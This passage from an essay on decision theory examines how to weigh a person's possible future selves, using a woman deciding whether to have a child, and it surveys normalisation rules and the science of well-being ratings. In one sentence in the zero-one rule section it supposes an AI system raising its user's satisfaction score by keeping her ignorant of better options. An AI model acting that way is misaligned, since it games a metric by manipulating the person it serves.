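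She gives the mirror-image answer about N's account. After either report, her chances of becoming C and N must add up to 100 per cent, and the only figures that fit both answers are an 80 per cent chance of becoming C after good news and a 20 per cent chance after bad. The two reports are equally likely, so overall she is as likely to become C as N. The adviser can now conclude that she splits her savings 80/20 because she gives C twice N's weight.

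This works only if the report changes Simone's odds and nothing else. If bad news made her long for a child, C's weight would rise as C's chance of existing fell, and the adviser would misread both. Baccelli points out that every solution of this kind needs some assumption that utility doesn't shift with the probabilities, and that the problem is hopeless without one.

Baccelli also disputes the common view that a person's choices can reveal her beliefs only when she can influence events. Some people judge each option by the least favourable probabilities they take seriously. The probabilities they use therefore differ between options, which can give an observer enough variation to identify their beliefs. An observer can't use this method for people who maximise expected utility, as Simone does here.

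When Simone can choose her future, she sets the probability of becoming each woman to one or zero. The adviser could therefore calculate the ratio of 1.5 without knowing anything about which woman she believed she would become.

### Weights on later years

Economists meet a similar difficulty with successive selves, even when a person's tastes never change. They usually describe her patience by a discount factor, the weight she gives to next year's utility relative to this year's. In a common model of repeated choice with a known amount of noise,

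log-odds of choosing a over b = difference in utility now + discount factor × difference in expected future value

A graduate who turns down a dull job with good prospects may care little about the future, or may just hate dull work. John Rust (1994), and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002), proved that choices alone cannot show which is true. Abbring and Daljord (2018) explain in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, for any discount factor from zero up to one, some set of current utilities reproduces the observed choices exactly. Researchers have therefore usually assumed a discount factor, such as 0.95.

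To estimate the discount factor, researchers need an exclusion restriction, which is something that changes the future but not the present. Some studies of green technology use regulations that will change a household's future costs but not its current ones. If households respond strongly, they must care about the future. The agency's interim report similarly changes Simone's odds without changing her weights. But Abbring and Daljord prove that one exclusion restriction generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, not always to a single one. The equation can have several solutions because future value also depends on the discount factor.

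Economic theory can also narrow the range of possible discount factors. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, studied which crops farmers planted in Story County, Iowa, between 2012 and 2023. For farmers who planted corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time, they assumed that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability. This let them place the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. Most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99, which would have been too high for these farmers.

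### Plans that people later revise

If Simone regularly changes her plans, an observer might suspect that her present self was giving her later selves too little weight when she made them. Psychologists and economists have often reasoned this way. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack when they ordered a week ahead, but only about 20 per cent did when they unexpectedly got to choose again on the day.

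Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with consistent preferences could produce these results. Suppose everyone has a 20 per cent chance of feeling gorged on the day, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5. Otherwise the unhealthy one is better by 1. Someone who can't tell in advance how she will feel should order the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38 per cent of people are in this position and the rest already know how they will feel, about half will order the healthy snack in advance and 20 per cent will choose it on the day. Everyone who switches will switch to the unhealthy snack.

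A consistent person in this model ranks her options today only by the average of the utilities she may have later, weighted by their probabilities. Strack and Taubinsky prove that revised choices rarely rule out such consistency. Their main theorem covers options that lie along a line, such as amounts of work to do today, where a person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. If researchers know her full ranking beforehand, they can rule out consistency only if she ranks one option above another at that point and is certain to reverse that ranking later.

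Fernando's plan to commit part of his pension to charity fits that pattern if he knows for certain that he will later want his children to have the money. In that case, he isn't deferring to his future self when he signs the agreement. But if he thought there was even a small chance that he would still prefer the charity, he could sign while deferring completely to his future selves. He might expect to care only slightly where the money went if he came to prefer his children, but a great deal if he still preferred the charity.

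Estimates of how strongly people favour the present are just as fragile. In one of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, people plan to do half of a task on the first of two days but do 45 per cent of it on average when that day comes. Strack and Taubinsky measure this bias with a number that is 1 for someone with no bias and below 1 for someone who favours the present. With the same data and assumed cost of effort, their estimate ranges from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what they assume people learned between planning and working. Data on whether people will pay to bind themselves to a plan doesn't determine the number either.

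Money paid much later can be used to compare how strongly a person prefers something at different times, provided that the money's value to her stays the same. Suppose that, when asked a week ahead, she would give up $1 of this money to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is a 20 per cent chance that she would give up $5 to get the healthy snack and an 80 per cent chance that she would give up $1 to get the unhealthy one. Her average value for the healthy snack over the unhealthy one has dropped to 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20, whereas a consistent person's would have stayed at $1. The adviser has no good with a fixed value to use in comparing C and N.

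### Three attempts to avoid the present self's verdict

Even if the adviser overcomes all these difficulties and learns exactly what weights Simone uses, he has learned only one self's opinion. C and N might each choose different weights, and it isn't obvious why Simone's should determine how much they count. Pettigrew examines three theories that would remove the conflict between selves or provide a more neutral way to resolve it, and rejects each as a general solution.

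One theory is that a person's basic values never change. Someone who enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays should order chocolate for Friday, even if she is ordering on Monday. She values the pleasure of eating throughout, and only the source of the pleasure changes. Pettigrew accepts this for desserts. For careers, he thinks the best candidate for the unchanging value is being in situations one endorses at the time. We would then judge a life by adding up how well each moment suits the person's self at that time.

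His main objection is that this makes it too easy to give up one's values. Aneri would have to join the police whenever the job would suit her later self even slightly better than conservation work suits her now, however much she would have to change. He asks what it would mean to value something if one would accept any change of values that brought more satisfaction afterwards. Applying the theory also requires knowing how strongly C endorses her life compared with how strongly N endorses hers, so the theory can't replace the weight the adviser is looking for.

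Another theory, close to Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 2006 proposal, relies on higher-order preferences, which are preferences about preferences. A man who now prefers a childless life might wish he wanted children. If so, the theory says he should adopt a child and become someone who does. This helps when a person's higher-order preferences stay the same, but they often change along with the ordinary ones. C may be glad she wants children, and N may be glad she doesn't. Appealing to a third level of preference raises the same problem again. Pettigrew adds that higher-order preferences have no automatic priority. Someone who loves reality television and wishes he loved Handel could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

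The most ambitious of the three theories holds that there is one true utility function, and that a person's values are her best estimates of it. Pettigrew says the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defends something like this view. In Pettigrew's example, Effie is twenty and wondering whether to join the army. She thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life is objectively worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5. By thirty she will be 90 per cent confident of one answer or the other, and will value it at either 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks these equally likely, and their average is 5. Her present and future selves don't compete, because her present estimate already takes account of what she expects to believe later.

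Future selves don't always know better. Someone who has just taken magic mushrooms may know that he will soon believe he is floating in outer space, but he shouldn't start believing it now. The theory can handle such cases by treating a later self's opinion as evidence, which may be good or bad. The present self can decide how far to trust the later one without being unfair to it, since both are trying to find out the same truth.

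Pettigrew objects that the theory needs far too many objective facts. Most people would agree that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but the theory also requires facts about whether conformity is better than self-direction, whether physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much. If those facts existed, the adviser would have his common scale. If they don't, C and N are not estimating the same quantity, and choosing by Simone's values alone can be unfair to them in a way that choosing by her beliefs alone is not.

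### How much authority the present self should have

An obvious reply is that Simone's present preferences already take her future selves into account. She cares now about what she thinks C and N are owed, so she need only do what she now wants most. Pettigrew grants that this would be right if utilities merely summarized a person's choices. The weight she gives her future selves would then be whatever her choices implied, and she couldn't get it wrong.

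He takes the other side, as do Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), who argue in *Preference Change* that preferences are mental states that cause choices. On that view, Simone's liking for her present way of life is distinct from the policy she adopts towards C and N. She can wonder what that policy ought to be, and her eventual choice will show which one she adopted, but not that it was right.

Simone still has some claim to authority. She is the only one of the three who exists, and neither C nor N can make the decision for her. Pettigrew's question about what it means to value something also counts in her favour, because a person who gave her present values no weight would hardly hold them. These are reasons to let Simone decide and to give her present values some weight, but they don't make her the best judge of how well off C and N would be.

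Pettigrew calls the alternative a tyranny of the current self. A present self with complete authority would let the person outgrow her values only if doing so served those same values. An AI that froze its user's present preferences would have the same fault. Simone is not impartial either. If she now lives much as N would, she may understand N better and sympathise with her more. Her answer could also depend on her age. At twenty-five she might give C half of N's weight and at thirty-five twice as much, even though the two possible women had not changed.

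Jamison and Wegener, in *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice*, go further and propose that people treat their future selves as truly separate persons, in their actual brain systems as well as in economic models. They add that society may have an interest in those selves' welfare. If future selves really were separate people, Simone would have no more right to decide how much C matters than how much her neighbour does. But even if they are not, she can misjudge what would be good for her, so one can still doubt her authority.

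How far the adviser should defer to Simone depends on why her ratio is 1.5 in N's favour. If she gives N a larger importance weight, her own values might reasonably decide the matter. If she thinks N's unit is larger, and there is a fact about that, she could be mistaken, just as she could be about a friend's. The adviser can't tell from her choices which reason she has.

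## Rules for putting two selves on one scale

The adviser could put C and N on one scale by following a rule instead of relying on Simone's judgement. Economists have proposed rules for comparing different people, and philosophers have proposed rules for comparing rival moral theories. Pettigrew credits R. A. Briggs with first raising the problem for the selves of a single person, in *Transformative Experience and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2015). If people are well off when they get what they prefer, it is hard to explain what would make one person better off than another, or make a policy help one of them more. Briggs argues that this old difficulty also arises within one life when an experience changes what the person prefers.

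A rule for comparing C and N has to convert one utility scale into the other, much as we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. We can convert any temperature if we know two matching points, such as water's freezing point (0°C, 32°F) and boiling point (100°C, 212°F). One point isn't enough, because the two kinds of degree might differ in size. Two matches are enough for utilities too, though justifying them is the hard part. Suppose C at 0 is exactly as well off as N at 0.2, and C at 1 is as well off as N at 0.7. Then a full step on C's scale is worth half a step on N's, and C at 0.7 is as well off as N would be at 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55.

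### The zero-one rule

Under the *zero-one rule*, each self's worst outcome gets 0, her best gets 1, and equal numbers stand for equal welfare. This fixes both the unit and the zero. So far, C's and N's scales have run from 0 to 1 only for convenience, but the rule makes their numbers directly comparable. If C works full-time and is at 0.7 while N is at 0.8, then under this rule N is better off and Simone should stay childless.

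The adviser must first decide which preferences to score. If he looks only at the women's preferences about having children, both get exactly what they want and the rule gives a tie. Baumann points out that this proves little, since a person can fully satisfy a preference for something awful. Bricker and Bykvist favour comparing satisfaction over a whole life. Baumann replies that a woman whose other preferences are easy to satisfy will score highly overall whether or not having a child was a good idea. This objection seems weak in Simone's case, because her decision will change many of those other preferences and she is choosing between whole lives.

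Baumann's main objection is harder to answer. Suppose a person's preferences are satisfied to degree 0.78, and she then learns of an option she likes better than any she had considered. The new option is now scored 1, everything else moves down the scale, and her satisfaction drops to 0.58, although nothing in her life has got worse. (For a drop of that size, the new option must beat the old best by just over a third of the old distance from worst to best.) If she later forgot about the option, her score would go back up, so an AI system that used the rule could raise its user's score by keeping her ignorant of better options. Baumann notes that Briggs makes the same objection.

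Pettigrew describes two characters who do this to themselves. Michael has a dark imagination and keeps thinking of more horrifying ways for a life to go. Each new horror becomes the 0 and moves everything else up the scale, so lemon ice cream becomes more and more valuable to him. Kimmy imagines ever more wonderful worlds, and her ice cream loses value. Pettigrew considers the reply that people do judge their lives like this. After a calamity, many report lower well-being for a time and then return to roughly their old level, perhaps because they have now seen how bad things can get. He answers that this would explain their reports, but that the reports don't measure how much they value what they have.

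Parenthood could have the same effect without any daydreaming. Suppose a woman's worst possible outcome is destitution, at 0, her best is at 1, and her ordinary life is at 0.5. Once she is a mother, she can also lose her child, and suppose this is worse than destitution by four times the distance between destitution and her best outcome. If nothing else has changed, rescaling puts destitution at 0.8, her ordinary life at 0.9 and her best outcome at 1. An adviser who used the zero-one rule would conclude that her ordinary days had become much better and that improving them now mattered only a fifth as much, even though the only change is that she has more to lose.

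Baumann rejects the rule and also holds that there is no fact about how satisfied a person is apart from a particular range of options. On his view, her satisfaction can be 0.78 relative to one range and 0.58 relative to another. C and N will almost certainly have different ranges, so saying that one is better off because her number is higher would be like calling Jill a better athlete than Jo because Jill came second in the high jump and Jo came third in the marathon. Baumann thinks comparisons of how much each woman gained by changing fail for the same reason.

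Some of this depends on limiting each self's range to the lives she happens to think of. The adviser could instead score both women over the same complete list of possible lives, so that neither score depended on what each woman could imagine. Baumann doubts that normal people can have preferences about such complete bundles, but the adviser has already idealised C and N well beyond normal people in his record. The adviser would still have to assume that the distance from worst to best is the same for a placid woman as for a passionate one.

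The objection also relies on a comparison of the kind Baumann rejects. When someone hears of a new option, we take her to be just as well off as she was before, so it seems absurd that the news makes her worse off. But that judgment compares her welfare across two ranges. Baumann could answer that this comparison is easy for one person on two consecutive days and impossible for C and N. But then different ranges aren't enough to rule out a comparison, and the argument refutes the zero-one rule without showing that every other rule must fail.

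### The equal-variance rule

In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend the *equal-variance rule*, which depends less on the extremes. It rescales each person's utilities until everyone's have the same variance. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is by averaging their squared distances from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that this rule is the most plausible way to give every person, or every moral theory, an equal say.

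Say that Simone's employer will move her to one of four towns. C needs to live near her parents in the fourth town and does not care which of the others she gets. N would be happy in the third or fourth.

| Self | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Town 4 | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.433 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

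To make the spreads equal, the adviser divides C's utilities by 0.433 and N's by 0.5. C's unit is then about 1.15 times N's (0.5 ÷ 0.433), whereas the zero-one rule makes the two units equal. If Simone's savings depended on these units, with even odds and equal importance weights, the equal-variance rule would move the split from 50/50 to about 57/43 in C's favour.

The result depends on how the adviser lists the outcomes. If he lists two districts of the fourth town separately, C's utilities are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and N's are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Their variances are equal, and C's advantage disappears. If he splits the first town instead, C's unit becomes about 1.22 times N's. He could avoid this by giving each outcome a share of the total, so that two districts together count for as much as one town. But he would need a reason for the shares, and different shares would produce different units.

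Equalizing the variances doesn't set the zero point of either woman's scale, because adding a constant to all her utilities leaves their variance unchanged. The adviser could also set each woman's mean to 0. C would then be at about 1.73 in the one town she likes, and N would be at 1 in either of the two she likes. C would count as much better off than N simply because fewer towns suit C.

A cruder method, the Borda count, uses only the order in which each self ranks the options. With five careers, a self's favourite gets 5 points and her least favourite gets 1. Pettigrew thinks the number of careers someone ranks between two others roughly indicates how much more she values one than the other. But two selves might both rank police work first, even though one loves it and hardly cares for the other four careers, while the other likes all five almost equally. If the first ranks librarian second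 and the other ranks it last, the count makes the other's preference for police work over the library four times as large as the first's, when it is actually weaker. Pettigrew would use such a method only when rankings are all he has.

None of these methods can detect how strongly a self cares overall. If C cared twice as much about everything, the adviser would get the same result, so he would be stipulating her unit rather than measuring it. The equal-variance rule makes more sense as a rule of fairness that sets the effective weights directly and leaves the units unknown. An equal say protects people who share a government from neighbours who claim to feel more strongly. C and N never share anything, but the same idea might appeal to Simone when she divides her savings between them. It helps her less in choosing between their lives, because that also requires a zero point.

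### Fixed points

Jacob Ross (2006) proposed another method for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Two theories about rights may differ on whether torturing ten people is worse than killing one, but not on outcomes in which nobody violates any rights. Ross takes two such outcomes that the theories rank as unequal, and sets each outcome's value to be the same in both theories. These two *fixed points* determine both the unit and the zero of the shared scale.

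Pettigrew thinks that matching utilities at two fixed points is unlikely to work for different people. Aneri and her neighbour may both not care whether the tree outside the front door is an ash or an oak, but we can't infer that having an ash there has the same utility for both. The method seems more promising for two selves of one person. If Aneri joins the police, she will value conformity more, but surely she will like chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as much as before, so the two flavours could serve as the fixed points.

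An example shows why Pettigrew rejects this. It uses his utilities for her two careers and assumes that having vanilla instead of chocolate lowers each by 1, with all the figures on one scale.

| Self | Police, chocolate | Police, vanilla | Conservation, chocolate | Conservation, vanilla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aneri now | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Aneri as a police officer | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

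A complete outcome has to specify everything Aneri cares about, including her career. Joining the police raises the value to her of every outcome in which she is a police officer and lowers the value of every outcome in which she is not, so no outcome has the same value for both of her possible selves.

Leaving the career unspecified doesn't help, because the utility of eating chocolate ice cream is then an average over the careers Aneri might have while eating it. If she now thinks the two careers equally likely, that average is 4. Once she has joined the police, she is certain of her career and the utility is 10. So eating chocolate ice cream is not a fixed point, even though her taste in ice cream is the same.

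The argument leaves out gambles. Suppose Aneri has a 4 in 11 chance of police work and a 7 in 11 chance of conservation work, with chocolate ice cream either way. She now values this gamble at (4 × 3 + 7 × 5)/11, or about 4.27. As a police officer, she values it at (4 × 10 + 7 × 1)/11, which is the same. With vanilla, both figures are about 3.27. So there are two fixed points after all, and there will always be some when a change raises the value of some outcomes and lowers that of others. But we could find these odds only because the utilities in the table were already on one scale. Without a common scale, Aneri would have to recognise that the gamble was worth exactly as much to her as before, and people rarely know this about themselves.

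### Fixed intervals

In the table, chocolate stays better than vanilla by 1 in either career, both before and after Aneri joins the police. Pettigrew suggests that she could truthfully mean this if she said her liking for ice cream hasn't changed. A *fixed interval* like this fixes the unit, because the gap must be the same size for both selves. It doesn't fix the zero, because adding a constant to all of one self's utilities doesn't change the gaps between them.

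Comparing the units of the two scales is enough to divide Simone's savings. Suppose a quiet seat on the train is better than a noisy one by 0.02 on C's scale and by 0.01 on N's. If motherhood doesn't affect how much Simone cares about quiet, N's unit is twice C's. With equal importance weights and even odds, she should split her savings 20/80. The assumption about quiet is risky, because C may have a two-year-old at home and want a quiet seat twice as much as N does. Their units would then be equal, and Simone should split the money 50/50.

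The choice between lives also needs a zero. The point where a self is indifferent, which Baumann relies on for his coarse comparisons, doesn't provide one. If a self is indifferent between an ash and an oak, the gap between them is zero, but she could be well or badly off with either. To set a common zero, C and N would each have to identify a life that was neither good nor bad for her, and the adviser would have to assume that those two lives were equally good. He would still need the unit after setting the zero this way.

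### Matching intervals

Pettigrew adopts a method that he calls the *matching-intervals* solution. It requires a self who has changed to judge how much more or less an outcome is worth to her than it used to be, and to match that change with a gap she remembers between two outcomes:

later value of an outcome = earlier value of that outcome ± earlier gap between two outcomes

In his example, Aneri the police officer judges that police work with chocolate ice cream has gained as much value for her as the difference she used to see between having chocolate and having vanilla. If chocolate was at 3 and vanilla at 2, the gain is 1, and police work with chocolate is now at 4. (In the table above it rises to 10, so she would have to match the gain to an earlier difference of 7.) Adding a similar judgement about a second outcome fixes both her unit and her zero relative to her earlier self.

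This method can also connect C with N. Neither has ever been the other, but both were once Simone. Say that Simone is indifferent between motherhood with part-time work and a childless life with long journeys, and values each at 50 on her own scale. C judges that motherhood has since gained as much value for her as Simone saw between two jobs, which were 30 apart, and that the childless life has lost as much as Simone saw between two flats, which were 20 apart. N matches both of her changes with the gap between the flats. On Simone's scale, this gives:

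| Outcome | Simone | C | N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motherhood with part-time work | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Childless life with long journeys | 50 | 30 | 70 |

If these are each woman's best and worst outcomes, the range from 0 to 1 corresponds to welfare from 30 to 80 for C and from 30 to 70 for N. C's welfare, at 0.7, is 30 + 0.7 × 50 = 65, and N's, at 0.8, is 30 + 0.8 × 40 = 62. Simone should now have the child, although the zero-one rule favoured a childless life. A small change in N's judgment would reverse this result. If she had judged that her childless life had gained 25 instead of 20, her welfare would be 66, and Simone should remain childless.

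People only have to compare differences, not say how intensely they want something in absolute terms. Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to expect, and it is easier than recognising a gamble whose value hasn't changed. The method also suits selves better than strangers, because C can remember having Simone's preferences but not a neighbour's. But her memory may mislead her. If she can't imagine life without her child, she may exaggerate how much more she values motherhood than she did as Simone, and N may likewise exaggerate how much more she values her freedom.

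A more awkward problem is that Simone must decide before either future self exists. She could try to predict their judgements, or learn from others. For example, the adoption agency that draws lots could ask winners and losers years later to compare themselves with the applicants they once were. The two groups started out alike on average, even in how strongly they wanted things, so their answers could put a typical mother and a typical childless applicant on one scale, which their choices could not do. This would require honest and accurate answers about the past, and it would help Simone only if she were a typical applicant.

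The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on transformative experience describes two objections from L. A. Paul's 2022 review of Pettigrew's book. The first is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like third parties, when the whole difficulty is how she can see them as herself. This may affect how much C and N should count, but Simone still needs to know how well C would fare, however closely she identifies with C. The second objection, that Pettigrew assumes selves can be meaningfully compared, applies directly to matching intervals. The entry mentions research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare as a sign that such comparisons are difficult. It leaves open whether Pettigrew's solution succeeds, but reports wide agreement that future preferences can matter only if some such comparison is possible.

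### Briggs's proposal

The same entry summarises Briggs's alternative, which is based on an idea of prudence. This alternative gives priority to the preferences a person actually has over those she would have had if things had gone differently. Her present preferences get no priority over her future ones, since both are preferences she actually has at some time.

If Simone has the child, C's preferences become actual and N's remain counterfactual. She would then have no reason to judge her life as a mother by the standards of a woman she never became. This may be a sensible attitude afterwards, but it doesn't settle the choice beforehand, because each option would make the preferences favouring it actual, so she still has to compare C with N. The savings case is no easier, because she has to divide the money between the two women and won't know whose preferences will be actual until the agency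 decides.

### Finding a weight or choosing one

Unlike the zero-one and equal-variance rules, the rules of fixed points, fixed intervals and matching intervals need a judgement that compares one self's attitudes with another's. If there is a fact about how strongly each self wants things, that judgement can be true or false, and the adviser could use it to discover a unit and a zero. In that case the information comes from the judgement, and the rule only extends it to the rest of the scale. The rule would work just as well with accurate judgements from another source, such as Harsanyi's method of imagining oneself as each person in turn. None of the rules reveals an importance weight.

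If desires have real strengths, as Pettigrew holds, then there is a fact for the judgements to be about. Jacob Barrett argues similarly that people who take well-being to depend on a person's own attitudes should measure it by how far her desires are satisfied, not her preferences, because otherwise they can't make sense of comparisons between people. A preference only ranks one thing above another, whereas a desire can be strong or weak in itself. Van der Deijl and Brouwer accept this reasoning but object that no desire theory plausibly explains what happens to well-being when someone gains or loses desires. Simone's choice is such a case, since C will have desires about her child that N never has. In reply, Barrett defends a "totalist" theory, which measures well-being by the total satisfaction of a person's desires. If he is right, the adviser would need to know how many desires each woman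 has as well as how strong they are.

All these rules except the Borda count start from utilities, and how to measure those utilities is disputed. Petronella Randell argues in *The value of risk in transformative experience* that the standard method goes wrong for choices like Simone's because it measures the value of outcomes a person is sure to get. Randell thinks that the risks of a transformative experience, such as regretting it or becoming someone one now finds morally objectionable, are part of its value. If so, Simone's 50 for motherhood may leave out some of what matters to her about becoming a mother, and C's and N's judgements would have the same error, since both women measure their changes from Simone's scale.

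## Asking people to judge their own lives

The adviser could ask the women themselves instead of applying a rule. C and N can each rate her own life and her earlier life as Simone. Simone can forecast how satisfied she would be as either of them.

| Judgement | What it could fix | What the adviser must assume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C and N rate their own lives | Unit and zero | Both women use the scale in the same way |
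| C and N rate Simone's past life | Unit or zero from one period, both from two | They remember accurately, or he knows how large their errors are |
| Simone forecasts her satisfaction as C and as N | Unit and zero | She predicts correctly |

None of these answers determines an importance weight. A woman who rates her life at 8 out of 10, for example, hasn't said how much that rating should count.

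### What a rating measures

Surveys usually ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. A common version, the Cantril ladder, tells them that the top step is the best possible life for them and the bottom step is the worst. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, use two numbers to connect a person's rating with how satisfied she really is. Rearranged, their equation is

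welfare = stretch × rating + shift

This has the same form as the conversion from utility to welfare, with the stretch setting the unit and the shift setting the zero. Suppose C rates her life at 7 and N rates hers at 8. If both use the scale in the same way, N is better off. But if C reserves the top step for a much better life, her stretch might be 1.2, and her 7 would equal 8.4 on N's scale. A shift of 1.5 instead of a stretch would also put her ahead, at 8.5.

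One rating from each woman is enough to choose between lives. To divide Simone's savings, the adviser would need each woman to rate her life both with and without the extra money.

The equation assumes that the steps are equal, so that going from 3 to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 7 to 8. Experiments mostly support this. In one that Prati and Senik describe, people matched ages to five labels running from "young" to "old" and divided the lifespan into equal 15-year intervals. It is harder to show that two people's steps match. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) lists this among the main reasons for scepticism about such scales, along with doubt about whether a person's 6 still means the same to her a year later.

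### How a new life can change the scale

People rate their lives against the other lives they think possible, and a big change can alter that comparison. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats an example of a person with chronic pain who rated it at 7 out of 10. After the worse pain of a kidney stone, the person rated the unchanged chronic pain at 5.

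Psychologists call this kind of change a response shift. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013), in *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, describe three components. A person may change what the numbers mean to her (recalibration), how much each part of life matters to her (reprioritization), or what she thinks a good life consists of (reconceptualization). The paper treats only recalibration, also called rescaling or scale norming, as measurement error. The other two are changes in the person, and we should expect both when Simone becomes C. The adviser therefore wants to remove only the recalibration from C's ratings.

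It is difficult to tell, even from detailed interviews, whether people have become more content or only rate their lives more generously. *Response shifting*, which brings together 14 interview studies of patients, reports that researchers inferred recalibration, a change in the standards patients judge by, in ten of the studies. Many patients compared themselves with people in poorer health, or lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. But someone who expects less may really be more content.

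Economists have the same dispute about why average life satisfaction in many countries has barely risen as incomes have grown. According to one theory, the hedonic treadmill, people's expectations rise with their incomes and cancel the benefit. According to the rescaling theory, people do become more satisfied but rate their lives more strictly. Prati and Senik point out that both theories predict the same ratings. Ukrainians, for example, rated their lives about as highly in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as they had in 2018. They may have adapted to the war or lowered their idea of the best possible life.

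### Patients and the public

Researchers have measured this problem most thoroughly in health. To compare treatments, health economists give each state of health a value, with 0 for death and 1 for perfect health. They can ask patients in that state to value it, or ask members of the public to imagine it and do the same, much as the adviser can ask C or Simone.

In some studies, people mark a point on a line between death and perfect health. Others use the *time trade-off*, in which people say how many of their remaining years they would give up to spend the rest in perfect health. Someone who expects to live 20 more years and would give up 5 of them values her health at 15/20, or 0.75.

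Patients usually value health states more highly than the public does. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) reports a meta-analysis of 40 comparisons from 30 studies, in which the average difference was 0.20 standard deviations. It was 0.67 in the six comparisons where patients valued their own health and 0.14 in the 34 where they valued a written description. In the time trade-off studies, the difference was 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale for patients' own health and 0.02 for descriptions. Few studies asked patients about their own health, and the contrast between the two kinds of study was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. But *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* describes the same pattern in an earlier meta-analysis.

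Three explanations are possible, and more than one may be true:

- **Adaptation:** patients find new ways to live well, so their lives really are better than they were at first.
- **Misprediction:** healthy people think about what they would lose, and don't foresee how far they would adapt.
- **Rescaling:** patients give higher numbers to lives that are no better than the public imagines.

The adviser should trust C over Simone if patients have adapted and the public has failed to foresee it, but C's rating will mislead him if patients have only rescaled. The small difference in ratings of written descriptions counts against general rescaling, because patients who had started rating everything more generously should have rated the descriptions more generously too. However, some patients may have had a milder condition than the one described to the public.

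Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *Are They Really That Happy?* (2008), tested for rescaling more directly. They asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate the quality of life in 25 conditions, ranging from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down. If patients were only using higher numbers, they would have rated every condition higher and ranked their own disease in the same place as the healthy group did. Both groups of patients ranked their own disease higher than the healthy group did, and there was no sign that they used the scale differently overall.

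This is good evidence that patients see their disease differently. But the rankings don't show how large the difference is, because ranks record only order. The test could also miss a patient who rated the 25 conditions by a general standard and her own life by the standard of people in her situation.

Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout did find signs of rescaling in a study of 44 people with recent spinal cord injuries. The patients valued their health three times, and also predicted how they would value it later or recalled how they had valued it earlier.

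| Valuation | Mark on a line | Time trade-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health after going home, predicted at the first interview | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Health after going home, predicted before discharge | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Health after going home, valued at the time | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Health before discharge, valued at the time | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Health before discharge, recalled at home | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The patients' predictions on the line were too high and their memories too low, but on the time trade-off both were accurate on average. If the patients had misjudged their recovery, they should have made similar mistakes on both measures, so the study concludes that the meaning of marks on the line had changed. The evidence is modest, because individual answers were less accurate on the time trade-off and, with so few patients, the first prediction could be 0.08 too low without the error being statistically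 significant.

Unlike a section of a line, a year of life has a fixed length, but its value to a person can vary. If C wants to live to see her child grow up, she may refuse to give up years that N would trade for better health. C's health would then appear better than N's, even if their backs were equally bad.

Adaptation is also less complete than people often suppose. Prati and Senik note that in Philip Brickman and colleagues' famous 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims, the accident victims rated themselves significantly less happy than the comparison group, though still above the middle of the scale. Many later writers nevertheless took the study to show that people's happiness recovers fully after paralysis.

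Governments disagree about whom to ask. According to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, British and Dutch health bodies use the public's values, while a Swedish agency prefers those of patients. One argument for using the public's values is that the public pays for the health system. That might justify giving the public the final say, but it doesn't make the public's predictions more accurate.

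### Giving everyone the same thing to rate

The adviser could find out how C and N use a scale by having both rate the same thing. Researchers often use *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary people's lives. If C consistently gives these people lower ratings than N does, C probably rates more strictly, and the adviser can correct for it. With two vignettes, he could work out both the stretch and the shift between their scales, just as two matching temperatures are enough to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

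This assumes that both women see the same life in the vignette. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt this. People differ in their sympathy for the imaginary person, and they may fill in missing details from their own lives. If a vignette described a tired woman with a toddler, C and N might picture very different lives.

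Benjamin and colleagues therefore added simpler calibration questions, such as how dark a circle is. They asked 3,358 people online 18 calibration questions, including some vignettes, and found that they could describe most people's use of the scale well with one shift up or down and one stretch per person. People who gave high numbers on the calibration questions also tended to rate their well-being highly. About three fifths of the variation in how people used the scale was common to all types of question.

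Correcting for these differences and for random errors reduced the estimated variance in well-being between people by more than half. But it hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with age, income and other characteristics. As a check, Benjamin and colleagues had people rate their own height from 0 to 100, and these ratings matched their height in ordinary units more closely after the correction.

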